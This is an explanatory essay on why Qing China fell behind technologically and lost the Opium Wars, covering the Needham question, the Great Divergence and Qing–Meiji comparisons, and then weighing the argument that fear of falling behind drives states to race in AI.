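# Qing China's technological decline and the Opium Wars as a motive for AI racing

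## The Opium Wars and the "century of humiliation"

China, under the Manchu-led Qing dynasty (1644–1912), lost the first Opium War to Britain (1839–42) and the second to Britain and France (1856–60). The victors took territory, money, trade rights and legal jurisdiction from China through what Chinese historians call the unequal treaties.

Writers on artificial intelligence use the Opium Wars to explain why a state, especially China, would feel that it has to keep up in AI. They argue that China fell behind in technology, stronger countries defeated it, and its leaders will not let that happen again with AI. This argument combines three claims, and someone can accept the first while still rejecting AI racing. The first is that backwardness was dangerous for the Qing, the second is about what governments believe today, and the third is that this belief causes or justifies AI racing, which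 means developing advanced AI faster and somewhat less cautiously to get ahead of a rival.

The historical part is official doctrine in China. On 29 November 2012, two weeks after becoming leader of the Chinese Communist Party, Xi Jinping visited an exhibition at the National Museum in Beijing. In his speech there, *Achieving Rejuvenation Is the Dream of the Chinese People*, Xi (2012) dated the nation's struggles from the Opium War and told party members to remember that "backwardness left us vulnerable to attack, whereas only development makes us strong". He did not mention AI in the speech, which China Daily (2024) was still carrying twelve years later.

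### The first war, 1839–42

From 1757 the Qing court confined European sea trade to a single port, Canton (now Guangzhou). According to *Rise or Resurgence*, a paper from the European Foundation for South Asian Studies (EFSAS), foreign merchants could deal only with licensed Chinese traders and had to leave the city for part of each year, and teaching them Chinese was a crime. Britain bought a lot of tea but sold little that Chinese buyers wanted, so it paid in silver. In 1793 the British envoy George Macartney showed the court British manufactured goods and asked the emperor for wider trade and a permanent embassy. The emperor refused both requests.

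Opium from British India closed the trade gap. The court had banned the drug in 1729, but British traders smuggled it in with the help of corrupt officials, and by the 1830s addiction was widespread and silver was leaving China. In 1839 the Daoguang Emperor sent a commissioner, Lin Zexu, to Canton to stop the trade. Lin confined the foreign merchants to their trading quarter until they gave up their opium. Charles Elliot, the British official who supervised the trade, told the merchants to comply and promised that the British government would compensate them, which turned the smugglers' loss into a claim between states. Over 23 days from 3 June, Lin's men destroyed about 1,000 tons of opium at Humen, near the mouth of the Pearl River. Lin also wrote to Queen Victoria asking her to end the trade.

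The British government sent a fleet to get the money and better terms of trade. In April 1840 an opposition motion in the House of Commons against the government's handling of China failed by only nine votes.

Britain used 37 ships and about 19,000 men during the war: 5,000 from the British Army, nearly 7,000 from the Indian Army, and the rest sailors and marines. The Qing had about 222,000 troops on paper. About 17,000 belonged to the Eight Banners, the dynasty's hereditary army, and the others to the Green Standard, a much larger garrison force.

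The battle at Chuenpi on 7 January 1841 shows the effect of the difference in equipment. Two forts there guarded the approach to Canton. About 2,000 Qing soldiers held the position, with 15 war junks in the bay behind. The British landed 1,500 men and also had the *Nemesis*, a steamer that the East India Company had sent from England. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The Hon. E.I. Co. Iron Steam Ship Nemesis*, the shipbuilder John Laird had built her as an experiment, and she was the first warship made entirely of iron. She was 184 feet long but needed only six feet of water, and her paddles could take her against wind and current into places where a large sailing warship would have run aground.

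The captain of the *Nemesis*, William Hutcheon Hall, first put an infantry regiment ashore and shelled the fort on the hill. He then rounded the point, firing grapeshot into the lower battery, and entered the shallow bay where the junks lay. The ship's first rocket went through the deck of one of the largest junks into its magazine, and the junk blew up with everyone on board. Ten more junks burned or exploded. The Qing side lost 277 killed, 467 wounded and 191 guns. *Battle at Chuenpe*, a British account from 1841, gives the British loss as none killed and 38 wounded. Thirty of the wounded were ashore, and most of those were burned when a magazine in the captured fort exploded by accident.

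According to another report from the time, reproduced on The Victorian Web, only one Chinese shot hit the *Nemesis* all day, and Elliot remarked that the steamer had done the work of two line-of-battle ships. These accounts come from British writers who were pleased with a new weapon, and the Chinese casualty figures are probably rough, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

Later battles followed the same pattern. In March 1841 a small British force with the *Nemesis* spent three days in a river channel that the Chinese had thought too shallow and winding for foreign ships. It captured six forts and 105 guns, with three of its men wounded. At Zhenhai in October, about 2,100 British troops defeated 8,000 or 9,000 defenders, losing three men, and then entered Ningbo unopposed. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing,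 meets the Yangtze. The fleet went on to Nanjing, where the Qing negotiators accepted British terms.

Britain and China signed the Treaty of Nanjing aboard HMS *Cornwallis* on 29 August 1842. China ceded Hong Kong Island and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars: six million for the destroyed opium, three million for debts Chinese merchants owed and twelve million for the cost of the war. It also opened Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to British trade alongside Canton, abolished the licensed merchants' monopoly and accepted fixed customs duties. In a supplementary treaty the next year, China agreed that British subjects in China would answer to British law (extraterritoriality) and that Britain would share any privilege China later gave another country. The two sides left the legal status of opium unsettled.

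### The second war, 1856–60

In October 1856 Qing officials at Canton boarded the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned vessel with a Hong Kong registration, and arrested its crew. British officials treated this as an insult to the British flag, although the registration had lapsed. France joined Britain's war against the Qing after a Chinese magistrate put a French missionary to death. The allies captured Canton at the end of 1857 and, in May 1858, the Taku forts, which guarded the river route to Tianjin and Beijing.

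In the Treaties of Tianjin (1858) the Qing agreed to let foreign diplomats live in Beijing, to open about ten more ports, to let foreigners travel and missionaries preach in the interior, and to pay further indemnities. A tariff agreement later that year legalized the opium trade by putting a duty on it.

The court had second thoughts about accepting the diplomats. By the time British and French envoys arrived in June 1859 to exchange the ratified treaties, the Qing commander at Taku had rebuilt the forts. His gunners repelled a British assault, and the British suffered more than 400 casualties and lost several gunboats. The allies returned in 1860 with an army of over 17,000, took the forts from the landward side and won a battle at Palikao, just outside Beijing. During the campaign, Qing officials seized a group of allied negotiators and their escort, many of whom died in captivity. French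 and British soldiers looted the emperor's Old Summer Palace, and on 18 October Lord Elgin, the British envoy, had his troops burn it in reprisal for the treatment of the captives.

Six days later the Qing signed the Convention of Peking with Britain, then a similar one with France. The court accepted the 1858 terms, gave Britain the Kowloon peninsula opposite Hong Kong, opened Tianjin and paid larger indemnities. Russia had not fought, but its diplomats used the crisis to obtain Outer Manchuria, by far China's largest loss of land in either war.

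### What technology decided

Better guns and steam power decided most of the battles. The defenders at Zhenhai outnumbered the British by about four to one but still lost. Many Qing soldiers still carried matchlock muskets, which rain could disable, and many of the guns in their forts could not turn to follow a moving ship. Steamers also let the British move beyond the coast and up the rivers, where they could threaten Beijing's grain supply.

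Weapons alone probably don't explain the whole result. The British could move along the coast faster than Qing reinforcements could march to meet them, as much because they controlled the sea as because they had steam power. Most of the 37 ships were wooden sailing vessels. The British also had supply problems, and disease killed hundreds of soldiers in the garrison on Zhoushan island in 1840, far more than Chinese fire killed in the whole war.

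The Qing command was poor. Generals at Canton reported defeats to the emperor as successes, and he dismissed one negotiator after another. After the battle at Chuenpi, Elliot and the Qing commissioner Qishan reached an outline settlement that included Hong Kong, but both governments disowned it and the war went on for another year and a half. In the summer of 1841 the emperor believed the trouble was over and ordered troops home to save money, a few weeks before the British attacked Xiamen.

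By the second war, the dynasty was also fighting a rebellion that threatened its survival. The Taiping rebels, whose leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, rose in 1851 and held Nanjing from 1853 until 1864. Common estimates put the deaths from that war at 20 million or more, while the first Opium War killed perhaps 3,100 Qing soldiers. The rebellion left the government few good troops to spare for the coast, and the 1859 victory at Taku suggests that Qing forces could do reasonably well when they had time to prepare and a competent commander. Historians disagree about how the technical gap had opened. Qing officials began a serious programme of buying and building Western arms only after the second defeat.

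### How the defeats became a political memory

"Century of humiliation" is the Chinese name for the period of foreign domination that began with the first Opium War. Accounts differ on when it ended. Metcalf (2020), in *The National Humiliation Narrative*, follows the Communist Party in dating its end to the party's civil war victory in 1949. The political scientist Zheng Wang, in *The Past's Transformative Power* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020), dates it to the defeat of Japan in 1945, when the Nationalists still governed China.

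The phrase "century of humiliation" came into use long after the Opium Wars. Fredman notes in *Chinese Exceptionalism* that Chinese writers began to discuss national humiliation in the last years of the Qing, and that the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular around 1915. It caught on after Japan presented the Chinese government with the Twenty-One Demands in January 1915, a secret list that would have given Japan extensive control over China. *National Humiliation and National Assertion* (2008) describes the episode as a milestone in the Chinese response to imperialism. Editors and textbook authors of the new republic then fitted earlier defeats, including the Opium Wars, into the same story. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek wrote a reminder to wipe out humiliation in his diary almost every day for some twenty years.

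The Communists at first had less use for the humiliation narrative. Mao Zedong announced in 1949 that "ours will no longer be a nation subject to insult and humiliation", which implied that the humiliation was over. In *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory*, the fullest study of what came next, Wang (2008) describes how party historians under Mao told a story of victory. They explained China's earlier weakness mainly by class struggle and the corruption of its own rulers, and treated foreign invasion as a secondary cause. Wang cites a search of the National Library of China's records that found no new book on national humiliation between 1947 and 1990.

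The saying "backwardness invites beatings" (*luohou jiuyao aida*) originated outside China, in a speech by Joseph Stalin against slowing Soviet industrialisation. He gave the speech, *The Tasks of Business Executives* (Stalin, 1931), on 4 February 1931 to a conference of industrial managers, some of whom wanted to know whether the pace could ease. Stalin replied that a slower pace would leave the country behind, and "those who fall behind get beaten". He listed those who had beaten old Russia, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons, and blamed the defeats on its military, cultural, political, industrial and agricultural backwardness. The Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries, he said, and had ten years to catch up.

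Chinese leaders applied the idea to their own history. In 1963 Mao wrote that nearly every imperialist power had attacked China in the century after 1840, and he blamed China's corrupt social system and its backward economy and technology. The slogan mentions only the backwardness. According to Wang, the party has used the slogan to justify its arms programmes, nuclear weapons and manned space flights.

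The version of this history that Chinese people under about fifty learned at school dates from after the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A few days after the crackdown, Deng Xiaoping told army commanders that the party's biggest mistake of the past decade had been in education, because it had taught people too little about what China used to be like. His successor, Jiang Zemin, wrote to the education ministry in March 1991 asking for lessons in modern history from kindergarten to university. The party issued formal instructions that August and launched the Patriotic Education Campaign at full scale in 1994.

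As a result, Wang writes, the 1992 textbooks replaced class struggle with foreign invasion as their main theme and presented China as a victim instead of a victor. Zuo Zongtang, a Qing general whom earlier books had condemned for crushing the Taiping rebels, became a hero because he had also fought the Russians. Modern Chinese history became a compulsory high-school course of 99 class-hours. From 1992 it was also tested in the politics paper that science and engineering candidates sat for university entrance. In 1995 the government named 100 model sites for patriotic education, 40 of which commemorated wars or conflicts with foreign countries.

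Wang has strong evidence of what the state taught but weaker evidence of what people came to believe, much of which he infers from the nationalism of young Chinese in the 1990s and 2000s. One critic told him that official patriotism was like a radio programme, which young people could switch off. Wang replied in 2020 that it had spread so far through schools, television and public ceremony that nobody could switch it off. He also admitted some surprise, because he had expected a generation that grew up in a prosperous country to care less about old injuries. Wang thought Xi had turned the humiliation story from a propaganda tool into the party's main ideology, with national "rejuvenation" as the goal.

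Other scholars have been more critical of the content. Denton, in *China Dreams and the "Road to Revival"*, treats Xi's programme as a thorough rewriting of the Chinese past, and ChinaFile's *The Danger of China's 'Chosen Trauma'* describes patriotic education as the state's way of filling the gap that Marxism left. "Chosen trauma" is the psychiatrist Vamik Volkan's term for a past disaster that a group builds into its identity and hands down. Wang points out that party leaders avoid talking about the disasters the party caused, including the famine of the late 1950s. But he writes that the invasions and war crimes in the textbooks did happen, even if pupils may not get the full picture.

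The slogan has critics in China as well. The historian Zhu Weizheng argued that the late Qing lost to the Western powers fundamentally because its political system was backward, and the writer Hu Haiou blamed backward ideas. Neither thought that a shortage of modern weapons was the root cause.

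## Why Qing China fell behind: the Needham question and its answers

People who say that China fell behind may mean that it did not produce modern science, that it did not industrialise, or that its armed forces became weaker than Europe's. These gaps opened at different times and probably had different causes. China lost the Opium Wars because of the military gap, but popular accounts often explain that gap with answers that scholars worked out for science or industry.

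### Science

The British biochemist Joseph Needham took up the history of Chinese science in 1937, after Chinese students in Cambridge told him about it. The volumes he began publishing in 1954 showed that gunpowder, the magnetic compass, paper and printing all came from China. He said the essential problem was why "modern science had not developed in Chinese civilization" but only in Europe. He also asked why, for some fifteen centuries before modern science arose, China had been better than Europe at putting knowledge of nature to practical use.

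Needham's own answer was political: China needed officials to run its irrigation works, and these officials kept merchants in a low position. In Europe the feudal aristocracy declined and merchants rose, and he thought capitalism and modern science grew up together as a result. The historian R. Bin Wong notes that Needham never researched Chinese politics and society as deeply as Chinese science.

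In *The Needham Puzzle* (1995), the economist Justin Yifu Lin proposes one answer to both of Needham's questions. He treats every attempt to improve a technique as a random draw, and an invention as a draw that beats the best technique in use. For most of history, farmers and artisans made these draws in the course of their work, so the country with the most people had the most inventions. China had about twice Europe's population until around 1300. But the better a technique is, the less likely the next draw is to beat it, and by the fourteenth century Chinese invention had slowed to small modifications. Europe escaped the same slowdown in the seventeenth century through experiment, which let one inventor make as many trials in a year as thousands of farmers made in their lifetimes. Science then kept raising the quality of the average draw.

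Lin blames the civil service examinations for China's failure to make this change. Government office was the best career, and candidates first had to memorise Confucian classics totalling 431,286 characters, which took six years at 200 characters a day. They then had to study commentaries several times as long, and those who passed spent their working lives seeking promotion. Clever people had little reason to learn mathematics or experimental method at any stage.

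Lin also has a good argument against Mark Elvin's older theory of a "high-level equilibrium trap", in which China had so many workers per acre that nobody needed machines to save labour. Population fell sharply in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and farmland per head rose from about 5.5 *mu* around 1100 to 8.7 in the 1390s (a *mu* is roughly a sixth of an acre). If crowding had stopped invention, invention should then have recovered. But of 68 major farm tools that appeared in imperial China, 35 date from 961–1279 and only four from 1369–1644.

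Lin's case about the examinations is weaker. The examinations already selected officials under the Song dynasty (960–1279), when China was at its most inventive. Lin can consistently reply that modern science needed scholars while craft invention did not. But he does not measure how talented people spent their time in China and Europe, and many clever Europeans also spent their youth studying Latin and theology.

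Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Tsinghua University, looks much further back, to the ancient Greeks. In *What Is Science?* (2016) he argues that science in the strict sense descends from them, because they pursued knowledge for its own sake as part of the education of a free person. China had excellent technique and careful records of nature, but people valued them for their uses. If Wu is right, China did not lose a lead in science around 1600, because it had never practised science in this sense. The sinologist Nathan Sivin objected to the whole question for a related reason, comparing asking why the scientific revolution did not happen in China to asking why your name is not on page three of today's newspaper.

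It is also unclear how much science had to do with the defeats of 1839–42. Lin himself says that historians still argue over whether science contributed much to the Industrial Revolution in the eighteenth century. Gunnery is a partial exception, since European artillery officers used the mathematics of air resistance that Benjamin Robins published in 1742. But mostly shipwrights and ironmasters built the iron steamers, and Britain had an industry for them to work in, which China lacked.

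### Industry

The Great Divergence is the widening gap in income and industry between western Europe and China. Kenneth Pomeranz popularised the term in his 2000 book of that name. He claimed that the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around Suzhou and present-day Shanghai, was as developed as Britain or the Netherlands as late as 1800. In his account, both ends of Eurasia were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre, and Britain escaped this shortage through coal and colonies. Pomeranz calculated that Britain would have needed about 15 million more acres of forest to replace the energy it got from coal around 1815. Replacing its American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the country's farmland. China had coal too, but most of it lay in the north-west, far from the delta's workshops.

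Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), emphasized prices. By his figures, an eighteenth-century London labourer earned roughly four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while a labourer in Beijing earned about enough for subsistence. Coal was also very cheap in Britain. A machine that used fuel and capital to save labour could therefore be profitable in Britain when it was not elsewhere. Allen estimated that a spinning jenny, an early machine that spun several threads at once, returned nearly 40 per cent a year in England and about 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. At Chinese wages, a merchant who understood the jenny perfectly would still have had good reason not to buy one.

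Other historians have questioned Allen's wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers took home considerably less than the rates in the account books, because contractors kept a share. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that English hand-spinners earned very little, which would have made the jenny less attractive. Allen disputes their figures.

Pomeranz's dating of the divergence has held up less well. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Stephen Broadberry and Runzhuo Zhai, 2025) compares new estimates of income per head going back to the Middle Ages. The region around the Song capital, Kaifeng, was probably the richest in the world in the eleventh century, with more than twice Britain's income per head. The Yangzi Delta was still roughly level with Britain and the Netherlands in the late seventeenth century. After about 1700 British income per head rose and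 the delta's fell, and by the 1820s the delta's was about half that of the Netherlands. Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date.

Broadberry and Zhai also ask how much of the growth came from using more labour, land, capital and schooling, and how much from using them better. Economists call the second part total factor productivity. British income per head grew by 0.34 per cent a year from the 1690s to the 1830s, and productivity accounts for 0.31 percentage points of that. In China productivity fell over the same period. Agriculture's share of English workers also fell, from nearly 60 per cent in 1500 to just over 30 per cent in 1800, while the Chinese share hardly changed between 1734 and 1898.

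The Chinese productivity numbers are rough. Broadberry and Zhai use the number of book titles as a stand-in for education, and in their preferred series they assume that capital grew in step with output. The economic historian Debin Ma, in On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, describes living standards in imperial China as flat rather than declining, though he too thinks the gap may have opened by 1700.

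By the time of the first Opium War, China had probably been falling behind in income per head for more than a century. It still had the largest economy in the world because it had so many people. If the Qing state had been able to tax that economy at British rates, it could have bought a large number of guns.

### Arms

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the best-known account of the military gap, Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese forces kept pace with European ones until the early eighteenth century. The Ming loyalist Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662, and in the 1680s Qing armies forced Russia to give up its fort at Albazin on the Amur River after two sieges. The Qing improved their weapons in those years because they were fighting serious enemies. By 1759 they had destroyed the Zunghars, the last great power of the steppe, and they had no comparable rival for the next eighty years.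 They still fought in Burma, Vietnam and Nepal and against rebels at home, but none of these wars pushed them to match the best artillery in the world. Meanwhile, the European powers fought each other in the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars.

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), the economist Philip Hoffman argues that Europeans dominated gunpowder technology by the 1700s, and that competition alone cannot explain this dominance because other parts of Eurasia also had wars. He uses a simple model to show when competition leads to better weapons.

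Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b to set up an army or navy and the taxes to support it, then chooses a quantity of military resources, z. Each unit costs ruler 1 an amount c1 and ruler 2 an amount c2, and these costs include the political trouble of raising the money. Ruler 1's chance of winning is their share of the total resources, so ruler 1's expected gain is

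P × z1/(z1 + z2) − c1 × z1 − b.

If both rulers fight and each makes the best reply to the other, their resources are z1 = P × c2/(c1 + c2)² and z2 = P × c1/(c1 + c2)², which total P/(c1 + c2). Ruler 1's expected gain is P × c2²/(c1 + c2)² − b, and ruler 2's is P × c1²/(c1 + c2)² − b. War happens only if the ruler with the higher costs expects at least to break even.

Suppose the prize P is 100, the fixed cost b is 10 and both rulers have a unit cost of 1. Each buys 25 units, so together they spend 50 on top of the fixed costs. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so they fight. If ruler 2's unit cost were 4 instead, ruler 2 would buy only 4 units, for 16, and have a one-in-five chance of winning. Its expected result would be 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, so it would stay out. Ruler 1 would then have nobody to fight, and neither would spend anything on war. With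 this prize and fixed cost, fighting stops being worthwhile for the weaker side once its unit cost is more than about 2.2 times its rival's.

| | Both unit costs 1 | Unit costs 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both fight | 50% each | 80% and 20% |
| Expected gain if both fight | 15 each | 54 and −6 |
| What happens | War | No war |
| Spending on the war itself | 50 | 0 |

Hoffman then adds learning. Each unit of resources that rulers put into war gives them a chance of finding a better weapon or tactic, so a military technology improves fastest where evenly matched rulers use it and spend heavily and often on war. A review on EH.net of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, lists his conditions as frequent war, high and steady military spending, the use of gunpowder, and few obstacles to adopting improvements. Europe had all of these, along with short distances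 and merchants who could lend money. China was far more powerful than most of its neighbours, like ruler 1 in the second case. Its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom guns were of limited use for a long time.

The model fits the eighteenth century better than the nineteenth. It assumes that a ruler who stays out of the contest loses nothing, which is reasonable for a king deciding whether to fight over a province. After 1842 the Qing could not stay out, because the British came to them. But part of the model still applies to the Qing, because a ruler gets less for each unit of effort when raising money is politically difficult, and for them it was very difficult.

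### Was it complacency?

In the popular story, the Qing fell behind because they were too proud to learn. The usual evidence is the Qianlong Emperor's 1793 letter to George III, a reply to the Macartney embassy. In the standard translation, he tells the king that China does not have "the slightest need of your country's manufactures".

Henrietta Harrison found in a 2017 article in the *American Historical Review* that few people paid the letter much attention before the 1910s, when an English translation made it famous. In the 1920s, Chinese archivists published a selection of documents about the embassy that favoured court ceremony and left out much of the military correspondence. In that correspondence, the emperor warned his officials that Britain was the strongest of the Western seafaring countries and might cause trouble, and he ordered them to strengthen the coastal defences. Joanna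 Waley-Cohen had argued in the same journal in 1993 that Qianlong took a close interest in Western technology, especially weapons, and that Jesuits at court helped with his artillery. In the letter, Qianlong refused particular requests, including one for a British base on an island near Zhoushan, and it is a poor guide to what he thought of British power.

Still, his orders did not produce a modern coastal defence. Macartney wrote in his journal that a few British frigates could destroy China's coastal shipping within weeks, and nearly fifty years later the forts were still an easy target. The court had noticed a threat but did very little about it over several reigns, apparently more because of peace and tight budgets than ignorance.

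The evidence of complacency is better for the 1860s, after the British had burned the Old Summer Palace. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) reports that the dominant conservative view then was that China had lost only because it held back, and could defeat the Europeans if it really wanted to.

Other officials had already drawn the opposite conclusion, and from about 1861 they ran the Self-Strengthening Movement, a programme to adopt Western arms, ships and industry. Provincial leaders founded the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 and a naval yard at Fuzhou in 1866. Li Hongzhang, the most powerful of them, built up the northern fleet around two German-made battleships, each heavier than any ship Japan had.

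In August 1884 a French squadron destroyed most of the Fuzhou fleet in under an hour. Ten years later the Japanese navy beat Li's fleet off the Yalu River. The Japanese had faster ships and quick-firing guns, while the Chinese crews were short of good shells. The court had bought no major warship for the fleet since 1888 and had spent some of the navy's money on a summer palace, although historians disagree about how much. China's other regional fleets mostly stayed out of the war with Japan.

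Haym and Motin conclude that the reforms were superficial. They never became national policy, officials lost interest in deeper military reform after putting down the Taiping rebels in 1864, and the Empress Dowager Cixi did not allow railways to develop until 1889. Stephen Halsey (2018), in *Warfare, Imperialism, and the Making of Modern Chinese History*, thinks historians have been too harsh because they judge the whole programme by the defeat of 1894–95. He prefers to compare the Qing with the parts of Asia and Africa that Europeans colonised, and to follow Chinese state-building up to 1950. That seems fair, since China kept its independence, unlike most states that met European armies in the nineteenth century. But the Qing reformers were trying to make China safe from attack, and by that standard they failed.

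### Qing China and Meiji Japan

Japan is the obvious comparison. The same Western navies forced it to sign unequal treaties in the 1850s, and it seemed less likely than China to catch up with the West. China had far more people and wealth and a centralised bureaucracy, while Japan's shogun only partly controlled some 260 domains, whose hereditary lords had their own administrations and soldiers.

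Haym and Motin call their explanation embeddedness. A state that has long been dominant has reason to trust its own methods, and its officials' careers and incomes depend on them. China had dominated its region for centuries, while Japan had long been a lesser power. China's defeat in 1842 had already worried Japan's leaders, and in 1863–64 Western ships shelled two of the country's strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū. Men from those domains led the Meiji Restoration, the change of regime in 1868 that began Japan's rapid modernisation.

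The new government moved almost at once to take control of revenue and the lords' power. The lords gave up their domain registers to the emperor in 1869, and in 1871 the government began replacing the domains with prefectures. It cut its stipends to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, and introduced conscription in 1873. It also replaced the village-based levy with a land tax on individual landholders. These changes met plenty of resistance, including samurai revolts between 1874 and 1877, which the conscript army defeated.

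The Qing had moved in the other direction. To beat the Taiping, the court had let provincial leaders raise their own armies, which were loyal to those leaders. Haym and Motin put the state's annual revenue at about 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and say that it had barely grown by 1890. Other estimates, which include new customs duties and a tax on goods in transit, show revenue at least doubling, so Haym and Motin's figure describes the land tax better than the total. Either way, revenue was very low for a country of several hundred million people. The diplomat and reformer Huang Zunxian thought China could raise five or six times as much and easily pay for railways, steamships and modern weapons. The court was afraid to try because it expected higher land taxes to cause revolts and local officials to keep the extra money.

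Embeddedness is plausible, but Haym and Motin identify it partly by the resistance to reform it is supposed to explain. They also have only two cases, China and Japan, which differed in other ways. Japan was much smaller and had no rebellion on the scale of the Taiping. Many Chinese still thought of their Manchu rulers as foreigners, so the court could not easily appeal to nationalism as the Meiji leaders did. And Japan's elite was hardly united in 1868. The reformers won a civil war first, and the elite was more united afterwards partly because they had removed their opponents.

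The Qing court eventually wanted deep reform. The emperor announced a sweeping programme in 1898, but a conservative coup ended it within months. Cixi herself called for reform in 1901, after foreign armies again occupied Beijing. In 1905 the court abolished the examinations that Lin blames for the lack of Chinese science. But the examinations had given local elites a reason to stay loyal, since the court controlled who passed. Haym and Motin count their abolition among the reasons the dynasty lost its hold on the provinces. The dynasty fell in the revolution of 1911–12.

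The lesson for a government depends on which answer it accepts. If complacency was the cause, attention and a decision to keep up might have been enough. If Andrade is right, the Qing needed to keep testing their forces against the best foreign practice during a long peace, which is harder, though a determined court could have attempted it. If Lin is right, the state needed to change what ambitious people studied and which careers rewarded them, and the benefits would have taken a generation or more to arrive. If Allen is right, rulers could have done even less, since no edict could have made Chinese labour expensive and coal cheap. And if the main problem was that the state could not tax its own economy or command its own armies, resolving to keep up was not enough. Li Hongzhang had that resolve in the 1870s, but he still had to pay for his ships out of a revenue system he could not reform.

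## The argument that falling behind forces states to race

Western steamships and guns became a problem for the Qing because other states had adopted them. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained his general theory of this kind of pressure, which he calls military–economic competition. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later moved to Google DeepMind.

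### Military–economic competition

Some historians of technology argue that a new technology only opens a door, and that people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any society can ignore a new technology at first. But if one society becomes richer or stronger by using it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that society. This can happen even when wars are rare, because governments prepare for wars they expect.

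Dafoe's main example is Japan, not China. The Tokugawa shoguns wanted little to do with the outside world for more than two centuries and kept a social order with the samurai at the top. In Dafoe's telling, the shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. The shogunate signed a treaty with him in 1854 and fell in 1868.

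China appears in this account only as a place where the Japanese could see what Europeans were doing. Dafoe had given Wiblin and Harris (2018) a shorter version, also about Perry, in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*.

Some of the details are doubtful. The historian David Howell has shown that Japanese farmers kept large numbers of guns and used them against wild animals, so the country never really lost the technology. Historians also disagree about whether the white flags story is true. But Japanese guns improved very little during the long peace, and foreign ships ended the old policy, which is what Dafoe needs for his argument.

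His other example, British electricity supply, is weaker. Britain had many small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local government, and Dafoe says it kept them until the Second World War made them too expensive. But in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid. Cost and the experience of the First World War had persuaded it, even though Britain faced no immediate military threat.

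Dafoe accepts that few cases are as clear as Japan's, because governments usually respond to a threat before anyone attacks. He compares them to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. Japan's leaders could already learn in this way from China's defeat in 1842.

### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. States that adopt advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage over states that do not.
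2. At least one rival will adopt it.
3. That rival will use its advantage against states that have not.
4. A state that starts late will not be able to recover in time.
5. So a state must adopt AI early.

Dafoe does not set the argument out in these steps, and he does not recommend racing, which he considers very dangerous.

**Will adopters gain a decisive advantage?** The *Nemesis* is good evidence that a technology can decide a battle, but AI is not a single weapon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, said in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream* (Wiblin and Harris 2020) that the Cold War is a poor comparison because each side could count the other's missiles. He expects AI to change many parts of armed forces at once, including logistics and communications. In the same interview, Wiblin recalled that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner preferred to compare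 AI with electricity.

An advantage of this kind would probably arrive more slowly than a fleet and give rivals more time to notice it, but it could still be decisive. Britain's industrial lead over China took more than a century to build up, and it made ships like the *Nemesis* possible.

**Will some rival adopt it?** The main objection comes from the social constructivists, historians and sociologists who study in detail how people develop technologies. They find rival designs, dead ends and decisions that could have gone differently, even in the history of the bicycle. They also object that people who call a technology inevitable are avoiding responsibility for choosing it. Some critics now say this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most tasks. They argue that if everyone assumes AGI is coming, citizens stop asking whether they want it.

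Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the constructivists miss competition because they look too closely. Wars are rare in the daily life of an engineer or an official but common over several centuries. He imagines some scientists who explain waves by the wind and others who explain them by thrown stones. Someone else notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The other scientists would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can explain how the Moon moves water.

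Dafoe partly concedes a weakness in this reply. If governments respond to attacks they only imagine, a critic can say that an ideology of national greatness drives them, and the same evidence will often fit both explanations.

States have also sometimes held back together. Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher at RAND, pointed out to 80,000 Hours in 2024 that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons would have seemed very unlikely in 1945. Dafoe thinks AI is harder to limit. He told Wiblin and Harris that nuclear energy was useful but never crucial, while AI could transform every part of the economy. Inspectors can also watch the stages of nuclear production that matter for bombs, but a powerful AI built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that some rival will adopt AI in general, but less certain that one will build the most dangerous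 systems, since only a few developers can afford to.

A rival that gains an advantage may not use it. Wiblin raised this objection with Dafoe, noting that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not choose its technology out of fear that France will invade. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said that fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences politics. Ding similarly thinks conquest benefits countries much less than it did before the world wars, because they can now trade for resources they once fought over.

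China today has nuclear weapons too, so nobody could repeat the British expedition up the Yangtze. This makes the third of the four premises the weakest for a nuclear power. One reply is that Britain never tried to conquer the Qing. It wanted money and better terms of trade, and a state with superior AI might also get what it wanted without an invasion. Another reply is that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Dafoe suggested in 2018 that better sensors and image analysis might locate most missile submarines and mobile launchers. He presented this as a possibility, and a government could reasonably prepare for it without joining a general race.

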